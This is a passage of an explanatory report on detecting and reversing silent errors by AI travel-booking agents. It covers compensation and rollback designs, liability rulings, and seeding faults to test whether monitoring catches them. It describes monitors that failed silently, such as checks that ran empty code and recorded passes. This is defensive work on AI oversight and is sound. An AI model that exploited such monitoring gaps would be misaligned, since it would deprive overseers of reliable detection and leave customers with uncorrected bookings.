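In one test, the agent had to book separate flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three attempts. *SagaLLM*, an earlier system that plans all the steps beforehand, succeeded once, and ordinary agents never did. With GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. Three attempts are too few for a firm comparison, and Perera and colleagues had to repair *SagaLLM*'s published code before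 they could run it. But RAC can leave people with bookings they don't want, even on a task designed for it.

A saga also relies on good records. *SagaLLM* (2025) keeps the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step, so it can compensate for a step long after the agent took it. A travel seller needs similar records if it finds a fault 10 days later.

### When compensation falls short

A compensating action can succeed technically and still leave the customer worse off. Suppose the agent cancels a $300 flight by mistake and the seller refunds it. If the same flight now costs $450, the customer needs another $150 to rebook it. Colleen McCarthy says she faced a similar shortfall after Delta refunded her. If the airline has resold the seat and the flight is full, the customer can't buy it back.

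*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. The old state must be fully recorded, the person or system reversing the action must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Flight bookings usually fail the last two, because the airline controls the record and can sell a released seat within seconds. The paper divides actions into five classes, shown here with invented travel examples.

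| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Searching for flights |
| Restorable | The seller can put the old state back exactly | Editing an internal note about a seat preference |
| Compensable | Another action reaches an acceptable result at a known cost | Booking a room that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Cancelling a ticket that only the airline's staff can reinstate |
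| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Sending one customer's passport details to another |

Under their suggested policy, an agent may take restorable actions alone but needs approval or an agreed budget for compensable ones. It must ask before every action that is hard to recover, and may never take an irreversible one alone. The classes are partly a matter of judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, his ratings matched the draft list for only 75. At a travel seller, an action can also change class overnight, for example when a hotel's free cancellation period ends.

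If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects. That is reasonable for a tool that prints a page, but dangerous for one that buys a non-refundable ticket. RAC also reverses everything, although a customer who can't get a rental car may prefer to keep her flight and hotel and take a train. The seller should ask her before cancelling either one.

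A refund can fail too, for example if the customer's card has expired or the payment system times out without confirming whether the money went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation, in which a tool makes a change but its confirmation never reaches the agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79% of the tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost and the software tried again, they recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete, and 58% of all runs produced a duplicate, which for a refund would mean paying the customer twice.

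When Sah and colleagues made every receiving system recognise repeated requests, the recovery rate rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. This worked only because all the systems took part; when the agent numbered its requests but many systems ignored the numbers, the recovery rate was 33%. A travel seller can number its refund requests, but relies on each airline and hotel to check the numbers.

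Failures halfway through a change were harder to recover from. In four tasks with several parts, simple retries and numbered requests never worked. Checking the record before trying again worked 26% of the time, but all the successes were in one task. Sah and colleagues did not test faults that occur while a change is being reversed, so the seller should treat every refund and cancellation as a new action with its own read-back. If 2% of refunds failed without an error message, four or five of the 220 customers would never get their money.

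### Holding back what can't be undone

A seller can avoid some reversals by delaying the steps it can't undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that queues an agent's irreversible actions and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. For the trip with three parts, the software would first confirm that a flight, a room and a car are all available, and would put each on hold if the supplier allows it. It would pay only after checking all three against the customer's request, so if there were no car, there would be nothing to refund.

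Chen and colleagues report fewer irreversible failures, but modestly more approvals and delay. Delaying bookings works less well when suppliers don't offer holds, because the last seat may sell while the software is still checking the hotel.

Few systems for AI agents can reverse an agent's actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design furthest ahead of the systems companies now run. It also notes that when several agents change the same records at once, reversing one agent's work can interfere with another's. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), a log of the agent's own steps isn't enough to protect outside systems, which need their own mechanisms, such as compensating transactions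 or protection against duplicates.

### Finding every affected customer

Once the seller understands one faulty booking, it can search for the others. Suppose the cause is the update that swaps the day and month, and that it affects 20 of the 300 date changes the agent makes each day. The search has seven steps:

1. Set the period. It starts with the update, or earlier if the cause is uncertain, and ends when the agent's last queued command has run. The CUSUM alarm's estimate of the starting point can help if there was no obvious change.
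2. Write a check for this particular fault. Here, it compares the date in the customer's own words with the date in the tool call. Test it on bookings already known to be faulty or sound.
3. Run the check over the old logs, including those from before the suspected start. If it finds faults there, extend the period until it finds none in several hundred date changes.
4. Query the supplier's current record for each flagged booking. Some customers will have corrected the mistake themselves, and may be owed only a change fee.
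5. Rank the remaining bookings by their next deadline, which may be the travel date or the end of a free cancellation period.
6. Ask each customer what she wants. Someone who noticed the new date may already have arranged her hotel and her time off around it.
7. Make the correction, read back the record and confirm that any refund has arrived.

When a customer is booked on the wrong flight, the seller should secure a seat on the right flight before cancelling the original booking. A saga undoes the booking steps in reverse order, which works when the customer no longer wants the trip, but here it could leave her without a flight.

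In the 11 days before detection, the agent handled 3,300 date changes, of which 220 were faulty. If the new check catches 95% of the faulty changes and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it will flag 240 changes, including 31 false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 40 hours, so five employees can finish in a day.

The check misses 11 faulty bookings. Reading a sample of the other 3,060 conversations would be a slow way to find them, since only about one in 280 contains a faulty booking. It would be faster to send all 3,300 customers a short message with the full date from the supplier's record and ask them to reply if the date is wrong. Some won't read it, but the message also goes to customers whose faulty bookings no check has found.

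Tracing is harder for a spreading fault, such as a false note about a hotel's cancellation terms, because no update marks when it began. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the stored records that led to it. The seller could then list every booking where the agent used the false note. Without these links, the seller would have to search for every conversation that mentions the hotel, and would miss any errors the note caused at other hotels.

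Restoring the saved copy of each reservation is risky because the customer may have added a bag or chosen a seat since the faulty change, and restoring would erase that. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of restoration on text files. It removed the agent's mistake, but in all eight cases with a later edit, it also erased that edit. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file. It kept the later edit in all eight cases and left the decision to a person where the agent's change and the later edit affected the same line.

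The invented seller can do the same with its reservations. It changes the date back only if the record still has the date the agent entered, and leaves bags and seats alone. If someone has changed the date again, an employee has to find out why.

### How long a booking can be reversed

A reversal window is the period in which the seller can undo a booking at no cost. The best-known one for flights comes from a US rule that requires airlines to let customers hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours. According to the eCFR, the official online version of US federal regulations, the rule applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure.

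The rule covers foreign airlines as well as American ones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013). The guidance also forbids airlines to deceive customers who ask about cancelling or changing a reservation during the 24-hour period. An airline's agent that wrongly tells a customer she must pay a penalty could therefore get the airline into trouble with both the customer and the regulator. Cathay Pacific's *US DOT 24hrs Rule*, a set of instructions for travel agencies, applies the rule to bookings made in the United States on any route, including bookings paid for with miles.

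If the invented seller learns of the fault from complaints that take 10 days to arrive, only the last day's 20 faulty bookings are less than 24 hours old. The other 200 are too old for free cancellation under this rule. The next table repeats the calculation for other ways of detecting the fault, assuming every faulty booking is a new flight reservation that the rule covers.

| How the seller detects the fault | Faults a day | Faulty bookings found | Less than 24 hours old |
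|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that each take 10 days | 20 | 220 | 20 (9%) |
| Complaints after varying delays, averaging 10 days | 20 | 87 | 20 (23%) |
| Complaints that each take 10 days | 60 | 620 | 60 (10%) |
| CUSUM on 40 reviewed conversations a day | 60 | 270 | 60 (22%) |
| CUSUM on an LLM judge's flags | 60 | 130 | 60 (46%) |
| CUSUM on read-backs | 60 | 21 | 21 (100%) |

Faster detection therefore means fewer faulty bookings and lets the seller cancel a larger share of them free of charge. A slow search reduces that share. If the seller with 220 faulty bookings stops the agent at once but takes eight hours to trace the customers, only about 13 bookings are still less than 24 hours old. The seller should deal with the newest bookings before it has finished searching for the older ones.

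The rule's limits reduce these numbers further. It doesn't cover flights booked within a week of departure, which made up about 22% of flight bookings in the Yahoo travel receipts. At that rate, only about 16 of the last day's 20 bookings would qualify. An airline can also comply by offering a free hold before payment instead of free cancellation afterwards.

The 24 hours run from the time of the reservation, and the regulation's wording doesn't give customers another 24 hours after a later change. A customer who booked in spring and has the agent move her flight in autumn may therefore have no free cancellation period if it picks the wrong date. The rule also doesn't help someone whose flight the agent has wrongly cancelled, because it only gives her a right to cancel a booking.

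Some airlines are more generous. The Vacationer, a travel website, quotes a Delta policy that allows cancellation until midnight on the day after purchase, or midnight on the day of departure if that comes first. A ticket bought just after midnight can then be cancelled for almost 48 hours, and one bought just before midnight for 24. If the average is 36 hours, about 30 of the 220 bookings would still be in time. According to the same website, American allows free cancellation of tickets bought at least two days before departure, instead of seven. Airlines change such policies, so the seller's software should store the current terms with each booking.

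A travel agency can sometimes void a ticket, cancelling the sale before it goes through the airline's accounts. The deadline depends on the agency's contracts and may be as early as the end of the day of purchase. After that, the agency has to request a refund under the fare's terms, which may not allow one. Because the US rule puts the duty on airlines, an agency should also check what each airline lets it cancel on a customer's behalf.

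Hotels usually set the free-cancellation deadline by the date of arrival. A flexible rate might allow free cancellation until two days before the stay, no matter when the guest booked, which makes slow detection less costly. A cheaper rate may not allow it at all. Suppose all 220 faulty bookings are hotel rooms with the two-day deadline, and half the guests book more than 20 days ahead, as in the Yahoo data. If lead times follow an exponential distribution, the seller can still cancel about 170 of the rooms free of charge, compared with 20 of the flights. If half the rooms are on non-refundable rates, the number falls to about 85.

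With several deadlines to watch, the order of work may look like this:

| Faulty booking | Next deadline | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tomorrow morning, wrong airport | Departure | Phones the customer immediately |
| Flight in six weeks, booked 20 hours ago | Free cancellation ends in 4 hours | Secures the right flight, then cancels the wrong one |
| Hotel next week, flexible rate | Free cancellation ends in 3 days | Contacts the customer today |
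| Flight in two months, booked 9 days ago | None, but the fare may rise | Contacts the customer this week |

Ranking the bookings by travel date alone would put the second customer below the third, and she would lose her free cancellation. If the faulty bookings are flights with the lead times in the Yahoo data, about 35 of the 220 are already past their travel date when the first complaint arrives. The seller can only compensate those customers.

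### Who pays

The best-known ruling on a travel company's AI is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after the trip.

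Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The correct policy was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

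The ruling supports a customer who relied on a false confirmation, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also about false information from a chatbot that had not changed or cancelled a booking. A seller whose agent changes the wrong flight might have even less of a defence, since its own software made the change, but Moffatt doesn't settle that question.

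More companies can be involved when an agent makes a booking. *AI Concierge Services*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a traveller flying to Rome whose AI agent books a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida. The hotel may blame the booking platform's data, the platform may blame the AI developer, and the developer may blame an unclear request. One of the first legal questions is whether the agent was acting for the traveller, the platform or the hotel. Terms of use may describe the agent as a tool with no authority to bind anyone, but a court may also consider how the service works and what the company told the customer.

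Sellers often try to limit their liability with terms that tell customers to check every confirmation. Morgan Lewis considers such terms less convincing when the company advertises the agent as a hands-free way to book. They are weaker still if the confirmation is false, as McCarthy's was. US consumer protection law also applies to AI systems. The firm quotes the Federal Trade Commission's statement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

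How much the traveller gets back depends on what the seller has agreed to cover. If the seller refunds a $200 room and the only replacement costs $600, the traveller is $400 worse off. Morgan Lewis recommends that contracts state whether reimbursement includes price differences, change fees, transport and other reasonable expenses. Contracts should also define what counts as a booking error, how customers can prove one and how soon they must report it. A short reporting deadline would make the reimbursement useless for silent failures. If customers had to report errors within 48 hours, most of those booked for the wrong date would lose their claim before they noticed the error.

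The seller may be able to recover some of the money from its AI developer or a supplier, but only if their contracts provide for it. A limit on liability that looks high enough for one wrong booking may be too low for a repeated fault. If each of the 220 customers lost as much as Moffatt did, their losses would total about C$143,000.

A seller that waits for complaints would probably pay much less, about C$7,200 if only 5% of those customers came forward. This gives the seller a financial reason not to look for the others, which is an argument for requiring the search in contracts or regulation. Keeping quiet is also risky, because customers who find out later can show that the seller knew about the fault and didn't warn them before they got to the airport.

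## Testing whether the monitoring works

A seller can trace and reverse faulty bookings only after its monitoring has found one. If the monitoring reports nothing for a week, the agent may be working well, or the monitoring may have broken.

The normal error rate is sometimes enough to show that a check has failed. If the invented seller's read-back catches 60% of 20 faults a day, it flags about 12, and a day with no flags would occur by chance about once in 160,000 days. Such a day almost certainly means that the read-back has failed. A lack of flags from a slower channel is much weaker evidence. Reviewers who read 40 random conversations a day recognise no faults on about three days in four, and a check for double charges may have nothing to find for months. The quickest way to learn whether these slower channels work is to plant a fault and see whether they catch it.

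### Checks that ran empty code

The program that ran the automatic checks in Wu's personal assistant looked for each check's code under one field name, but 67 checks had it under another. For months, it found no code for these checks, ran an empty program instead and recorded a pass for each one.

Wu required anyone adding a check to deliberately cause the fault it should detect. One new check passed when it should have failed, which led Wu to the 67 empty checks. The same rule exposed checks that searched for a phrase and found it in their own text. In another incident, the summary counted only results marked "fail". It left out checks that had crashed, which the system marked "error", so the audit reported that everything was in order.

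An update could delete the comparison step from the invented seller's read-back in the same way. The read-back would still query the airline, finish on time and report no mismatch. The alarm for missing read-backs would not go off, because it counts completed read-backs.

### Faults that nobody has imagined

The existing checks would not have fully caught any of the 15 incidents Wu audited, though they might have given a partial warning of two. Twelve of the faults involved something no check had ever covered. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 kinds of fault.

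The zero is partly a result of how Wu chose the incidents. The 13 comes from the people who built the checks, and it includes kinds that the new checks only partly cover.

Still, the difference suggests that a check written after an incident will probably catch a repeat, provided it looks for every fault of that kind. Wu once added a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automatic tool left out the same line in eight others. After Wu turned a lesson into a scan of all the code, that kind of fault did not recur during the study. But more checks like these will not find faults that nobody has thought of. To find those, the seller depends on customers, reviewers who read random conversations, and employees who try to book a trip as a customer would.

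Deliberately looking for faults can reveal some that nobody had anticipated. Wu also sabotaged the system in 16 ways, ten that repeated past incidents and six that tested suspected weaknesses. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added new checks to address the weaknesses.

### How to plant a fault

A seeded fault is a known error that the seller plants to see whether its monitoring finds it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), which studies faults in the messages between AI agents, gives the reason for doing this. Many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use. For a travel seller, the procedure might be:

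1. Choose the types. Take about half from past incidents, such as swapped dates, and invent the rest. Someone who did not build the checks should do the inventing, because the builders will tend to think of faults they already check for.
2. Create test bookings. Each has an invented customer, a test payment card and a place in the supplier's test system, so it takes no real seat or room. It must pass through the same checks, alarms and review queues as a real booking.
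3. Plant the fault and record it separately. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a small program sits between the agent and its tools, introduces a chosen fault under set conditions, and writes each one to a separate record. The seller's record should also contain the correct result.
4. Hide the labels. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step as faulted in the log. This helps engineers, but it would give a reviewer or an LLM judge the answer. Staff should know that the seller plants faults, but not when or where.
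5. Add sound bookings that look suspicious, such as a customer who really does want to cancel both flights. Otherwise, a check that flags everything would get a perfect score.
6. Record whether anyone caught the fault, who did, and how long it took. After a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, count it as missed and delete the test booking.

A large share of the planted faults should be plausible but wrong data. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the results that tools returned to five agent setups. The setups passed 92% of the tests in which the tool malfunctioned, but only 48% of those in which the data was bad.

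Altering a tool's result tests the agent as well as the monitoring. If the agent notices the bad data and stops, there is no faulty booking to find, so the seller should leave that case out of the catch rate. To test the monitoring alone, the seller can write a wrong date directly into the test record and have the agent's message confirm the correct date.

Reviewers who read a random 2% of conversations will see only about one of 50 planted faults, so the seller has to put the planted conversations into their queue. Adding two a day to the usual 40 would raise the share of faulty conversations from 1% to almost 6%. The measured catch rate might then be higher than in normal work, because faults would no longer be rare. Adding one every second working day would keep the share near 2%, but planting all 50 would take 100 working days.

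### Reading the result

Suppose the invented seller plants 50 faults and its reviewers catch 35. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If the reviewers check a random 2% of bookings, the first fault they recognise could therefore be, on average, somewhere from the 62nd to the 89th. To measure a 70% catch rate to within 5 percentage points, the seller would have to plant about 320 faults.

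The average can also hide a complete failure. Here is one way to reach 35 out of 50:

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Flight home missing from the record | 10 of 10 |
| Customer charged twice | 10 of 10 |
| Day and month swapped | 8 of 10 |
| Quoted price leaves out the bag | 7 of 10 |
| Agent wrongly says that Tuesday is full | 0 of 10 |

With ten misses out of ten, the true catch rate could still be as high as 26%, but the seller should assume for now that nobody is checking the agent's searches. The 70% catch rate applies only to this mix of faults. If most of the agent's real faults are of the last type, the real rate is far lower.

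Planting single faults measures the catch rate but not the number of faults before detection, which also depends on the error-rate alarm and the person who answers it. The seller can measure that number with a drill that imitates the bad software change by adding 40 faulty test bookings a day to the usual 20 faults. If the read-back works as assumed, the CUSUM should raise the alarm in about eight hours, after about 21 real and planted faults. If a day passes without an alarm, part of the monitoring has probably failed. A manager who knows about the drill should be ready to end it before anyone switches off a healthy agent.

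A test result goes out of date when the agent, the judge or a check changes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends recalibrating alarm thresholds on a regular schedule and after events such as model updates. Those are sensible times to plant faults again.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

The seller can also estimate how many real faults its monitoring has missed by comparing two channels that check the same bookings. Suppose its read-back and its LLM judge both cover the same 5,000 conversations, which takes two and a half days. After staff discard the false alarms, the read-back has found 30 faults and the judge 20, with 12 found by both.

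The judge found 12 of the read-back's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

which here is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two channels together found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different faults, so 12 remain unseen. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator and notes its earlier use in software inspections with two independent reviewers. With numbers this small it is imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the unseen faults runs from about 4 to 31.

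The calculation assumes that the two channels find faults independently. If both are better at catching obvious faults, it underestimates the total. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each channel catches 60% of the 50 obvious ones but only 10% of the 50 subtle ones. Each channel then finds 35 faults on average, and about 18.5 of these are found by both. The formula gives a total of 66 instead of 100, because the overlap, which is nearly all obvious faults, makes both channels look more thorough than they are. A fault that neither channel can detect, such as a misread "Tuesday", is missing from the estimate entirely.

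Two readers of the same transcripts are likely to have this problem. For the two readers in *Catching One in Five*, the formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, which would mean they missed only one between them. The true number could be much higher if both overlooked the same subtle defects.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the read-back finds mostly wrong records and the judge finds mostly misleading sentences, so their findings share few faults. If they share none, the formula divides by zero.

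*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for some software bugs being easier to find than others. These versions work better with more channels. For document inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum. A seller with only two channels should choose two that use different evidence, and treat the result as a lower limit if both find mainly the obvious faults.

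### What an operator should report

Wu proposes that incident reports on AI agents record how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. A travel seller should also record how many bookings went wrong and how it responded. The last column uses the invented update that swaps the day and month and causes 20 faults a day.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | From the first faulty interaction until a person recognises the fault | 11 days |
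| Faults before detection | Faulty interactions completed in that time | 220 |
| Who noticed | Customer, reviewer, other employee, automatic alarm or outsider | A customer |
| Time to stop | From recognition until the agent can no longer repeat the fault | 8 hours, with 7 more faults |
| Share reversed | Customers who got what they had asked for at no extra cost, divided by everyone affected | 180 of 227, or 79% |

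The seller should report the median and the 95th percentile of the detection lag over a year. Suppose it finds 20 separate faults, 18 of them after half a day, one after 30 days and one after 60. The median is half a day and the 95th percentile is 30 days. The average is about five days, which isn't close to any of the actual lags. With fewer than about 20 faults, listing every lag is better. The seller also has to revise old figures whenever it discovers a fault that was already present in an earlier year.

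Recording who noticed each fault shows how much the automatic monitoring contributes. People found roughly 70% of Wu's silent failures, but reported only 38.3% of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite. A seller whose customers find most of its faults has weak monitoring, even if its median lag is short.

### What current schemes ask for

The European Commission published a draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, in September 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues propose another. Neither form would yield all five measures.

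| Measure | Draft EU form | Form by Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Yes, from the incident and detection dates | Yes, with each date marked as known, estimated or unknown |
| Faults before detection | Only the estimated number of users affected | Only the numbers of users and others affected |
| Who noticed | Contact details of the "initial reporter" | Only the role of the person submitting the report |
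| Time to stop | No separate field | Only the date when the system returned to normal |
| Share reversed | Only a description of remedial actions | No |

The draft EU form has a field for the "date and time" of detection, but its specified format includes only the year, month and day. A fault that the invented seller caught in five hours would usually appear to have no lag. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission also leaves "end date" undefined, so it could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm ended. Their own definition, a return to normal functioning, would overstate the time to stop for a seller that switches off its agent within minutes but spends a week on the repair.

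A seller would rarely have to fill in the EU form. The law defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights, and it leaves out near misses. The reporting duty also covers only high-risk systems. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, lists high-risk uses such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement, but not ordinary travel booking. The duty was to start in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), but the central bank now gives December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. For most booking agents, these measures would therefore be voluntary.

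Research on AI agents has concentrated on the causes of incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. A seller needs the same logs to find the first faulty interaction and calculate the detection lag.

Official guidance on monitoring is less specific. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes gaps in monitoring but does not prescribe measures to fill them. It draws on three workshops on deployed AI and a review of 87 papers, and reports a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. Workshop participants also said that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly, and that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

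Sidhu and colleagues advise companies to set a target for the mean time to detection, with rules for what happens when they exceed it. The mean can be low even if a few faults go undetected for months, so the seller should also set a target for the 95th percentile. Sidhu and colleagues also advise recording how many incidents the alarms miss. A company cannot count those directly, so it would have to estimate the number from planted faults or from the overlap between the faults that two channels detect.
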